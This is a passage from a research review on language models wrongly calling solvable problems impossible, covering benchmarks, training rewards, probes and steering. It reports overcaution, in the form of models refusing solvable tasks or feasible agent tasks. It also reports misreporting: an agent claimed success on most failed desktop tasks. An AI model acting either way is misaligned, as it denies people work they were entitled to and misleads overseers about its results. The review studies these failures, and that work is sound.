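| Gemini 2.5 Pro, friends | 8 | 16 of 1,530 (1.0%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Grok 3 Mini at low effort, graph | 8 | 143 of 1,530 (9.3%) | 17 of 143 (12%) |
| Grok 3 Mini at high effort, graph | 12 | 24 of 1,250 (1.9%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

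Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than any of these. It was wrong on more than 10% of colorable graphs in the graph wording and more than 20% in the friends wording, mostly because it called them impossible.

In most benchmarks, models miss broken problems much more often than they reject sound ones, but here the pattern was reversed. Almost every model's most common error was calling a colorable graph impossible to color, even after allowing for the larger number of colorable graphs. These claims of impossibility were still far more reliable than o1-preview's. DeepSeek-R1 erred less often on uncolorable graphs than on colorable ones, so it must have correctly rejected at least 97% of the uncolorable ones. When the problems were worded in terms of graphs, the precision of its claims was therefore about 96% or higher, on a set in which 39% of the graphs were uncolorable.

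Attributing the errors to invented edges relies on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect how they reached their answers. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore ran a test that uses only the final answers. They had noticed that models tend to invent edges between the highest-numbered vertices, especially between 6 and 7 when the numbering runs from 0 to 7. In the friends wording, the models most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list.

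The researchers generated 400 colorable graphs with many edges, where adding a single edge could always make the graph uncolorable. They then generated another 400 with the same numbers of edges, but these all lacked an edge between vertices 6 and 7 and would become uncolorable if it were added. If invented edges cause false claims, the second set should produce the most. For almost all models and wordings, false claims were more common in the first new set than in the original graphs, and more common still in the second. This is good evidence that invented edges cause false claims and do not just appear alongside them.

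The same study weakens the case for another explanation, that models search for a coloring, fail to find one and conclude that none exists. Heyman and Zylberberg had earlier found more errors on graphs that are hard to color "greedily", meaning one vertex at a time without ever going back, but those graphs also tend to have more edges. When they compared 711 colorable graphs, analyzing those with 19 edges and those with 20 separately, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the graphs that were harder to color greedily, whereas failed searches should have caused more errors on those graphs.

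Some models may still make false claims because they fail to finish their search. At low effort, Grok 3 Mini made 126 false claims that its detected edge errors do not explain. At high effort, it made none on the same graphs with the same wording. The extra reasoning may have let it finish its search, but it could equally have let it correct other mistakes. The counts of invented edges are also minimums, because Heyman and Zylberberg searched the text with programs that could miss some. They did not look for edges that a model had forgotten.

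Many replies contained invented edges but did not end in a false claim, because the graph was uncolorable anyway, it was still colorable with the extra edge, or the model noticed its mistake. Invented edges help to explain why larger graphs with more colors remained difficult for models that had nearly mastered the eight-vertex ones. On 500 graphs with twelve vertices and six colors, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, made errors in up to a few percent of replies. Most of these errors were false claims of impossibility, and invented edges could account for most of those claims in three of the four combinations of model and wording.

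Models can also invent a constraint by misreading a real one. *SATQuest* (2025), a benchmark of logic problems, gives examples in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B misunderstood "or". One condition required variable 5 or variable 1 to be false. DeepSeek-R1 at one point took it to mean that both must be false, which could rule out every real solution. The benchmark does not report how often such misreadings led a model to say that no solution existed.

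### Satisfiable formulas

Graph coloring is a special case of a problem called satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The usual test formulas are lists of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", that must all be true at once. A program called a SAT solver can determine with certainty whether formulas of the sizes in these studies are satisfiable, so a reply of "unsatisfiable" to a satisfiable formula is unambiguously a false claim of impossibility.

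Most models seem to lean towards "satisfiable". *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on random formulas with 75 variables and three literals per clause. Such formulas switch sharply from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable as the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.26. At 3.5 clauses per variable, all the test formulas were satisfiable, and most models were right on nearly all of them. At 5 or more, almost none were satisfiable, and most models' accuracy fell towards zero. These models avoided false claims of impossibility mainly by calling nearly every formula satisfiable.

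OpenAI's o1 was the exception in accuracy at 3.5 clauses per variable, where any "unsatisfiable" reply is false. Zhang and colleagues found that o1 said "unsatisfiable" more often than the other strong performers. GPT-5 did best overall, and it called fewer formulas satisfiable as the number of clauses rose, though the decline was too gradual. The study charts these rates without breaking down the wrong replies, so it shows o1's tendency to say "unsatisfiable" more clearly than how often o1 says so falsely.

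A model can guess the likely answer from the number of clauses, so Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They started from an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with one small edit, such as negating a variable in a single clause. They measured the share of pairs in which a model classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero on this measure, even though it classifies half the formulas correctly.

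This score also puts an upper limit on the false-claim rate, because a model that wrongly calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable fails that pair. With 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%, so it made this mistake on at most 21% of the satisfiable formulas. The true figure could be much lower, because the 21% also includes pairs where it got only the unsatisfiable formula wrong. With 50 variables, it scored 35%, but about four in five runs did not finish, so that result is weak evidence of the false-claim rate.

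*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler formulas, with two parts to each clause, and turns them into short texts about teams, doors or lights. In one family, the first group of clauses contains only positive statements, the second contains only negated ones, and a single clause links the groups. Making the first group's variables true and the second group's false satisfies every clause except the link. Changing one value then satisfies the link as well, so every formula in the family is satisfiable. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of 60 prompts on which each called the formula satisfiable.

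| Clauses | Llama-3.3-70B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Qwen3-Next-80B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 98.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 48.3 | 91.7 | 100 |
| 200 | 98.3 | 65.0 | 93.3 | 73.3 |

The remainder in each cell is an upper limit on the false-claim rate, because Es-sebbani and colleagues also count cut-off and unreadable replies as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often ran past the output limit, which could account for most of its low scores. gpt-oss-120b made no false claims on formulas with up to 100 clauses, but may have made them on as many as 27% of those with 200. The same model rejected 14 of Yang and Wang's 30 valid mechanics problems as too laborious, so difficulty seems to matter for it here too, though the 27% may include unfinished replies.

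Llama's high scores are misleading. When a model answered "satisfiable", it also had to give an assignment, which a program checked. At 200 clauses Llama called 98.3% of the formulas satisfiable but did not give a single valid assignment. It also called 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B called 80% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable at the study's "frontier" difficulty levels. A model this biased toward answering "satisfiable" will rarely call a formula unsatisfiable when it isn't, but its answers give almost no information about which formulas are satisfiable.

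Es-sebbani and colleagues don't require such evidence for "unsatisfiable", although two-part clauses make it easy to supply. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. An unsatisfiable formula made of such clauses always contains a chain of these steps from some statement to its opposite, and another chain back. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" force x to be true, while "not x or z" and "not x or not z" force it to be false. If a benchmark asked for the chains, a program could check claims of impossibility as strictly as it checks assignments, and it would reject every false one.

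### The river-crossing dispute

Automatic checking is only as reliable as the labels it uses. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely publicized study from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles pass a certain size. In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be in the presence of another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. The models did worse on this puzzle than on the others and rarely got past the first few moves.

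The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs, which cannot be solved with a three-seat boat. Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves this for the older puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, in which the cannibals on a bank must never outnumber any missionaries there. The proof also applies to actors and agents. When there are agents on a bank, every actor there must have their own agent present, so the actors cannot outnumber the agents. Any valid crossing would therefore also solve the older puzzle, with agents as missionaries and actors as cannibals.

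Efimova's argument about four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-seat boat can serve as a model of how to support an impossibility claim. The people and the boat have only 26 permitted arrangements. Legal moves connect the starting arrangement to ten others, but the final arrangement belongs to a separate group of 11, so no sequence of moves can reach it. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits for the puzzle with actors and agents: at most three pairs can cross with a two-seat boat and at most five with a three-seat boat, while a four-seat boat was enough in every case tested.

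*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out the error and argued that models had scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors. Its point about the six pairs is still correct, because it follows from Efimova's proof.

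The claim about what the models replied has much less support. Neither Lawsen nor Shojaee and colleagues report how many replies called the puzzle impossible. The prompt required a list of boat moves and offered no way to say that there was none. Shojaee and colleagues also filtered the replies for the requested format, including the list of moves, so they might have excluded a reply that said only "this is impossible" instead of scoring it zero. "Impossible" was the right answer to these puzzles, but it's unclear whether any model gave it.

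In a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs because larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They maintain that their main finding stands, because most models already fail with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. Three pairs can cross with a two-seat boat, so those models failed a solvable puzzle.

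Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat and had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat. The earlier collapse with six or more pairs was therefore an artifact of the test, but the model still struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report only successes and failures, so it is unclear whether the model ever declared one of these hard but solvable crossings impossible.

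Shojaee and colleagues used a program to check whether each move in the models' answers was legal and the final state correct, but this does not establish that a solution exists. A search would have settled that quickly, because six pairs and a boat have only 8,192 possible placements on the two banks. Even a few impossible problems labeled "solvable" matter when false claims are rare. If one in every 100 problems with that label were impossible, a model that never made a mistake would appear to have a false-claim rate of 1%, about seven times the rate a model needs for 90% precision when 2% of problems are broken.

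## Experiments that change the model: training rewards and steering

Researchers can also keep the problems fixed and change the model, either by training it with a different reward or by altering its internal state as it writes. If false claims then become more or less common, the change probably caused the difference. Comparing finished models, such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, gives weaker evidence about causes because they differ in many ways at once. However, most experiments that change the model aim to make it detect more unsolvable problems, and few count false claims separately.

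### Separate rewards for "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities"

Peng and colleagues built their dataset, UnsolvableQA, to train models as well as test them. Besides Game24 and mazes, it contains Hitori (a puzzle about shading cells in a grid), problems that ask for a route visiting every point in a graph exactly once, and problems from the AIME competition. To make the unsolvable AIME problems, they used a DeepSeek reasoning model to plan a contradiction in a worked solution and then write a new problem around it.

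In one number problem, N is the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694. The problem also requires N and 5 + 694 to leave the same remainder when divided by 7. The remainders are 3 and 6, so the conditions conflict, but a solver discovers this only after finding N.

In their training method, UnsolvableRL, the replies "unsolvable" and "beyond my capabilities" earn different rewards.

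| Reply | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | Positive if the model's accuracy on its sampled replies is below a target, negative if above | Same rule |

The target accuracy rises during training, from 40% towards 100%. This keeps the admission of failure worthwhile on hard problems as the model improves.

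Peng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in four ways, for 120 steps each, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the training data. The table shows the percentage of solvable problems solved and the percentage of unsolvable problems detected.

| Training | 1.7B: solved | 1.7B: detected | 4B: solved | 4B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 41.7 | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 22.2 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
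| Solvable problems only, penalty | 26.5 | 4.2 | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 21.6 | 85.0 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Both kinds, penalty | 24.2 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 81.5 |

In all four comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy on solvable problems and lowered detection of unsolvable ones. When the 1.7B model was trained only on solvable problems, its detection rate was 68.8% without the penalty and 4.2% with it. In that training, the penalty could apply only when the model called a solvable problem unsolvable. If the model had never done so, the two runs would have differed only by chance, so it must have made enough false claims in training for the penalty to change its behavior.

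The penalty suppressed true claims of unsolvability along with false ones, which suggests that the model could not tell the two apart well. In both runs, the model solved almost none of the open easy mazes, but its detection of blocked ones fell from 93.6% to zero. The high detection rate therefore looks more like the result of a tendency to call mazes unsolvable than of an ability to recognize blocked ones.

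The runs on solvable problems without a penalty are relevant to Ren and colleagues' suspicion that such training leads models to blame the question when they fail. These runs never gave a point for the reply "unsolvable", yet both Qwen models called many more unsolvable problems unsolvable afterwards. The reward for "beyond my capabilities" may have made the models give up more often in general. But the same training cut the detection rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 34.6% to 4.1%, so training on solvable problems does not always have this effect.

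### What accuracy on solvable problems hides

As with ReliableMath, accuracy on solvable problems doesn't distinguish false claims that a problem is unsolvable or underdetermined from wrong answers. Peng and colleagues' appendix tables don't distinguish them either. The tables include a rejection rate, but it combines solvable and unsolvable problems and appears to count only responses of "beyond my capabilities".

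Accuracy sets an upper limit on false claims. After 320 steps of training, the 4B model solved 96.5% of the open easy mazes, so it called at most 3.5% of them blocked. It detected 98.9% of the blocked easy mazes. It solved 65.8% of the open hard mazes, so it could have called up to 34.2% of them blocked, and that limit is too loose to be useful.

For the 4B model trained on both kinds of problem, the penalty raised average accuracy across the seven test sets by two points, and nearly all of that gain came from the hard mazes. Accuracy there rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, while detection fell from 89.5% to 79.8%. The most likely explanation is that the model trained without a penalty called many open hard mazes blocked. The penalty may also have made the model better at finding routes by making it try more often.

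In short runs of 40 steps, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 again increased accuracy on solvable problems, from 47.0% to 47.9%, and reduced detection of unsolvable ones, from 75.8% to 69.4%. Peng and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is the best value, but their summary score gives solvable and unsolvable problems equal weight. On these figures, the larger penalty would produce more correct replies overall if fewer than about 12% of problems were unsolvable. The best penalty therefore depends on how common unsolvable problems are, though the 12% figure is uncertain because the 0.9-point gain in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

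After the full training, the 4B model solved more of the solvable problems (69.4%) and detected more of the unsolvable ones (87.5%). A greater willingness to say "unsolvable" cannot explain both gains. On Zebra Logic, a kind of logic puzzle absent from the training data, the smaller model's detection rate rose from 36.0% to 47.3%, but the share of solvable puzzles it solved fell from 9.0% to 5.3%. This is the result to expect if training made the model more willing to call any unfamiliar puzzle unsolvable.

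### The comparison with TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a simpler reward for factual questions, which does not distinguish between reasons for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compared it with a reward that gives abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers.

Scoring abstentions above errors was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B abstain on almost half the questions. Across four question sets, without documents to consult, the model trained on the two-level reward answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% wrongly, and never abstained. With the three-level reward, it answered 31.0% correctly and 20.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 48.5%.

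Wei and colleagues explain the effect by how the training method compares sampled replies within a group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more common, but if it also contains a right answer, they become less common. On solvable mathematics problems, groups without a right answer would come mainly from problems too hard for the model. A grader that accepted "the problem lacks information" as an abstention would then reinforce false impossibility claims as much as honest uncertainty.

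Peng and colleagues trained the Qwen models with TruthRL for comparison and concluded that it makes models refuse too much. For the 1.7B model, they report 39.0% accuracy and an 18.6% rejection rate with TruthRL, against 45.5% and 10.6% with their own method. But this accuracy is their summary score, which also counts detection, and the figures for their own method match those for the version trained without unsolvable problems or a penalty. On solvable problems alone, that version and TruthRL score about the same, at 22.2% and 22.9% for the 1.7B model and 57.7% and 57.0% for the 4B model.

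TruthRL's extra refusals therefore replaced few, if any, right answers in this comparison. If the rejection rate counts only "beyond my capabilities", these refusals were also admissions of the model's limits, not false claims about the problem. The version of UnsolvableRL with both unsolvable problems and the penalty does beat TruthRL on both measures. With the 4B model, it solves 62.6% of solvable problems and detects 81.5% of unsolvable ones, against 57.0% and 62.1% for TruthRL.

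### Training models to notice missing data

Two studies from 2026 train models to abstain when a question lacks information, and both report results on answerable questions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, observe that models often notice that information is missing and answer anyway. A 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recognized missing information in 45.3% of underspecified questions but abstained on only 18.6%.

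The Judge-Then-Solve method requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what it knows, checks whether anything is missing, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The model first learns this format by imitating 1,091 examples, then trains with reinforcement learning, where it loses one point for abstaining on an answerable question. That is twice the penalty in UnsolvableRL.

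| Training | 14B: answerable questions answered | 14B: underspecified questions abstained on | Qwen3-30B: answerable questions answered | Qwen3-30B: underspecified questions abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 18.6% | 100.0% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 99.4% | 52.7% | 99.0% | 63.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no early verdict | 97.7% | 61.1% | 98.4% | 69.2% |
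| Judge-Then-Solve | 92.4% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 72.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve, the two models failed to answer 7.6% and 5.3% of the answerable questions. These figures are close to false-claim rates, because the format requires a model to call a question unanswerable before it abstains. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the 14B model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3-30B.

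The last two rows suggest that the early verdict causes much of the increase. Both methods include imitation and adjust the reward for length, but only Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before solving it. It more than tripled the share of answerable questions left unanswered, from 2.3% to 7.6% and from 1.6% to 5.3%. An early verdict may cause false claims because the model cannot use a successful solution as evidence that the question was answerable. Some contradictions also become visible only late in the work, as in the problem about 5694.

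Imitation training also led to false claims, because the examples taught the models to reject questions and they rejected some answerable ones. The models had answered nearly all the answerable questions before training, but after the imitation stage they answered only 88.9% and 76.8%. Reinforcement learning, which penalized wrongly abstaining, partly corrected this, raising the rates to 94.1% and 95.9% before Gu and colleagues added the length adjustment.

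Gu and colleagues accept a small loss on answerable questions in settings such as medicine, where an unsupported answer can do harm. Whether that loss is acceptable also depends on how common underspecified questions are. If 2% of questions were underspecified and every abstention counted as a claim of impossibility, 64% of the 14B model's such claims would be true after plain reinforcement learning, but only 19% after Judge-Then-Solve.

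### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reward models for stopping once they notice that information is missing. A judging model finds the first sentence of the reasoning that mentions a gap. The reward, called SURE, is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × e,

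where e is the share of the reasoning that comes after that sentence. If no sentence mentions a gap, e is zero.

The formula works well when a fact really is missing, but it can encourage false claims that an answerable problem lacks one. Suppose a model is solving an answerable problem and wrongly remarks in sentence 10 that a fact is missing. If it stops there and abstains, its reward is 0.5. If it continues to sentence 100, e is 0.9, so its reward is 0.55 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. Continuing gives a higher expected reward only if the model's chance of answering correctly exceeds e, which is 90% here. The formula does not guarantee more false claims, though, because the model could also learn not to make the mistaken remark.

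In practice, SURE lowered accuracy on answerable questions only slightly on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. SURE raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 17 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3 points. A reward for correctness alone lowered that accuracy by 2 points, and one that also penalized every token beyond a set length lowered it by 9.

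The 9-point loss is consistent with the theoretical prediction that penalizing models for long reasoning favors giving up, but does not confirm it. A model that reasons less will also make more ordinary mistakes, and the accuracy scores do not separate these from abstentions.

In a separate test, Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions after SURE training, even though the average loss of accuracy was only 3 points. There is no matching figure for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of this the training caused. The prompt may have caused some of it, because it warned that information might be missing and told the model to stop immediately if it was.

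Results on grade-school problems suggest that longer training may reduce accuracy on answerable problems further. In all four models, this accuracy was lower at the end of SURE training than at an earlier checkpoint, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 95.4% to 76.2%. These drops are hard to reconcile with the small average loss. A greater tendency to abstain would not easily explain Qwen's drop, because its abstention on the unanswerable problems also fell, from 76.6% to 72.6%.

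### Reading solvability from a model's internal state

A language model represents every token as a long list of numbers at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels, such as "solvable" and "unsolvable". The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and a list further along that direction gets a higher total.

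As a two-number example, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the internal state is (1, −2). The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, which the probe classifies as "solvable" if its threshold is zero. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the state while the model is writing. Adding three times the direction changes the state to (2.8, 0.4) and the score to 2, which the probe classifies as "unsolvable". The model's reply may or may not change as well.

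Probes can often distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five reasoning models. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and mostly exceeded 80% by the end.

Liu and colleagues then used the probes to interrupt the reasoning. When a probe classified a question as unanswerable, they added an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to abstain. On hard mathematics problems, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. The change in their accuracy on answerable questions ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.5 points. But the models already got 30–39% of the answerable questions wrong, so they could have wrongly abstained on many of those without lowering their accuracy. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method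 on Qwen3-4B, the model wrongly abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions.

A probe can also fail on problems unlike those used to set it up. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it would wrongly stop about 5% of well-posed grade-school problems. In two 14B models, it stopped 3% to 6% of the well-posed problems in two similar benchmarks, but 31% to 41% in two others. Xie and colleagues suggest that the internal states mix several kinds of information and that the probe relied on some unrelated to solvability.

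They also tried a rule that uses only the written reasoning and stops a model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" appear unusually often. One version of this rule wrongly stopped the same two models on at most 5% of the well-posed problems in each of the four benchmarks. On these tests, the models' words were a more reliable warning sign than the probe.

### Steering a model towards "unsolvable"

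*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) trained two probes on each of seven models, using the problems from ReliableMath. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether a problem is unsolvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's reply treats it as unsolvable. The two probes' directions overlap only partly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

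The knowledge and verbalization probes cannot establish everything their names imply. The knowledge probe was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it may partly detect traces of the editing that made a problem unsolvable. The verbalization probe was trained on internal states recorded throughout the model's reply, and that reply can include the words of the verdict.

Before steering the models, Xiros and colleagues tried prompting them. One prompt allowed the answer "unsolvable", and a stronger one added that the problem was "highly likely" to be unsolvable. With stronger hints, the models abstained more often on unsolvable problems. False abstentions on solvable problems also increased, but remained low under every prompt. Xiros and colleagues show these rates only in a chart. Yang and Wang's warning did more noticeable harm on difficult mechanics problems, so the low false-abstention rates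 may not hold for other material.

The prompts changed the verbalization signal much more than the knowledge signal. In Gemma-4-31B, the stronger hint reversed the verbalization probe's prediction alone in 55.2% of cases involving unsolvable problems, and the knowledge probe's prediction alone in 8.4%. Hints therefore seem to mainly affect whether a model treats a problem as unsolvable in its reply, and to leave the model's information about the problem mostly unchanged.

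Steering had a far larger effect on solvable problems. Xiros and colleagues tested 280 of them, adding the directions to the internal state of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model abstained on about 1% of these problems without steering, and on roughly 60% to 80% with strong steering along the verbalization direction or both directions combined. The problems and the model's weights were the same, so steering caused the increase in false abstentions.

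They then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe put the chance that the problem was unsolvable above 50%. This kept abstention low on solvable problems while raising it on unsolvable ones, and it also worked on Qwen3-30B. But it depends on the knowledge probe being right, and the probe that Xie and colleagues tested was unreliable on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Neither form of steering produced a statistically significant change in how often Gemma-4-31B or Llama-3.1-8B abstained, although the steering moved their internal states along the intended directions. A probe can therefore find a signal that has no detectable influence on what the model writes.

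For the Qwen models, the experiment shows that pushing the internal state in a certain direction is enough to produce false claims, but the models' ordinary false claims may arise differently. A strong push might override the model's assessment of the problem, whereas an unsteered model might make the same claim because it invented a constraint or lost track of a fact. Xiros and colleagues report no comparison with an equally strong push in a random direction, which would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

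A better test of ordinary false claims would be to subtract the verbalization direction while a model works on solvable problems that it usually calls unsolvable. If the model then gave right answers instead, the direction would probably be part of the cause. If it gave wrong answers, the direction might control only how the model reports a failure. The 280 problems don't suit this test because the unsteered model abstained on only about three of them. Graph-coloring problems that often lead to false claims would give a clearer result.

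## Reports from use and what a false claim costs

Outside benchmarks, people usually don't know in advance whether a problem has a solution. They discover that a claim of impossibility was false only if someone solves the problem anyway, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total. The records vary a lot in quality, from exact counts of refusals to remarks on internet forums.

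### The cycle double cover proof

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of loops that together use each edge exactly twice. For a triangle, the collection is the triangle itself, counted twice.

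Much of OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is about not giving up. It told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, not to answer that the conjecture was open, and not to return an explanation of why it was difficult. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". In the earlier scoring model, assuming that a proof exists sets u, the probability that the problem is unsolvable, to zero, so claiming impossibility is never worthwhile.

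Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks most of the prompt serves to get the model to make the necessary effort. Howlett adds that many mathematicians have seen models avoid attempting new proofs by pointing to earlier human failures, but gives no counts. The weakest evidence comes from the forum Hacker News, where a user replying to mNovak reported that models had refused to attempt the P versus NP problem because it was too hard. The user named no model and posted no transcript, and the problem may in fact have been too hard for those models.

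The proof shows that the model could prove the conjecture, but not that it needed the instructions to persist. OpenAI's document includes no run without them. The same prompt also allowed up to 64 agents to work in parallel, demanded a wide range of approaches, and had some agents look for errors in every candidate proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour, so the agents cannot have followed the eight-hour minimum literally. Even if this was the only attempt, a single success is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%.

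A controlled test would run the same agents with and without the instructions to persist. If all four runs with the instructions succeeded and all four without them failed, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03). The test should also include false conjectures, because a model that assumes a proof exists may be more likely to accept a faulty one. Researchers would need to read the failed replies too, because a run can give up too early without falsely claiming that the problem is impossible. For example, a run that stopped at "This conjecture is open" before July 2026 would have made a true statement.

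### Failed attempts and abandoned plans

The same model can also greatly overestimate its chances of solving open problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had it list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The forecasts were somewhat informative, since a solved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

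This result doesn't rule out excessive pessimism elsewhere. The model chose the conjectures, so the list left out any it considered unpromising. Those are the ones it would be most likely to dismiss wrongly, and nobody tested how many of them it could have solved.

The 78 failures show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of impossibility. Others settled three of those conjectures after the model made its forecasts. For the remaining 75, Khaitan and colleagues claimed only partial progress, and the system recorded the smallest obstacle left in each case. Mathematicians can see from such a record where the attempt stopped, and it does not imply that the conjecture cannot be settled.

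*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted open problems collected mainly from researchers at ETH Zurich. Some of its outputs mostly explained why a problem was difficult and made little progress on it. These explanations may be correct, so the outputs are evidence of unsuccessful attempts, not of false claims.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, found a related error in the middle of proof attempts. When a model reached a difficult step, it tended to switch to a different plan, and after several rounds it had developed none of its plans far enough. They attribute this to a failure to distinguish a fixable mistake from an approach that could not work. The model misjudges an approach rather than the problem itself. A model that wrongly discarded every workable approach might then call the problem unsolvable, but An and colleagues do not report that happening.

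The proof system QED uses a separate agent to decide, after each failed proof, whether to repair the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new one. A simpler version that only alternated between searching and checking kept changing its strategy on two probability problems and solved neither. Its manuscripts were at most 10 pages long, whereas the version with the separate agent produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages that an expert accepted. GPT-5.5 Pro was asked directly for a proof five times per problem, and every proof it produced lacked essential steps.

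This is moderately good evidence that unstable plans hold models back. But An and colleagues chose the two problems partly because QED had already solved them, which favors QED in the comparison. They also do not report whether the plans the simpler version abandoned would have worked, so the claim that models drop workable plans rests mainly on their experience with these systems.

### Agents that report a task as infeasible

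*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of false refusals by an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools or through a computer's screen. It tested an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work. The research group Epoch AI says that about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, typically because they ask for something that an application does not support.

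Before the agent changed anything, a "gate" inspected files and windows, searched the web, and decided whether the task was feasible. It refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-claim rate extends only to about 1.1%. Requiring the gate to gather evidence first may partly explain the low rate, but it was not compared with a gate that judged from the instructions alone.

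When the agent failed a task that had passed the gate, it almost always made the opposite error, claiming success on 64 of 71 such tasks. Six of the other seven ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one, so the agent never declared a failure itself. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then reported the task as done.

In *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) give their agent rules that distinguish a failed search from an impossible task. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its strategy, but it needs separate evidence before it can stop and call the task infeasible. The benefit of this rule is unclear, because removing the whole component that contains it lowered the success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 71.67% to 71.63%.

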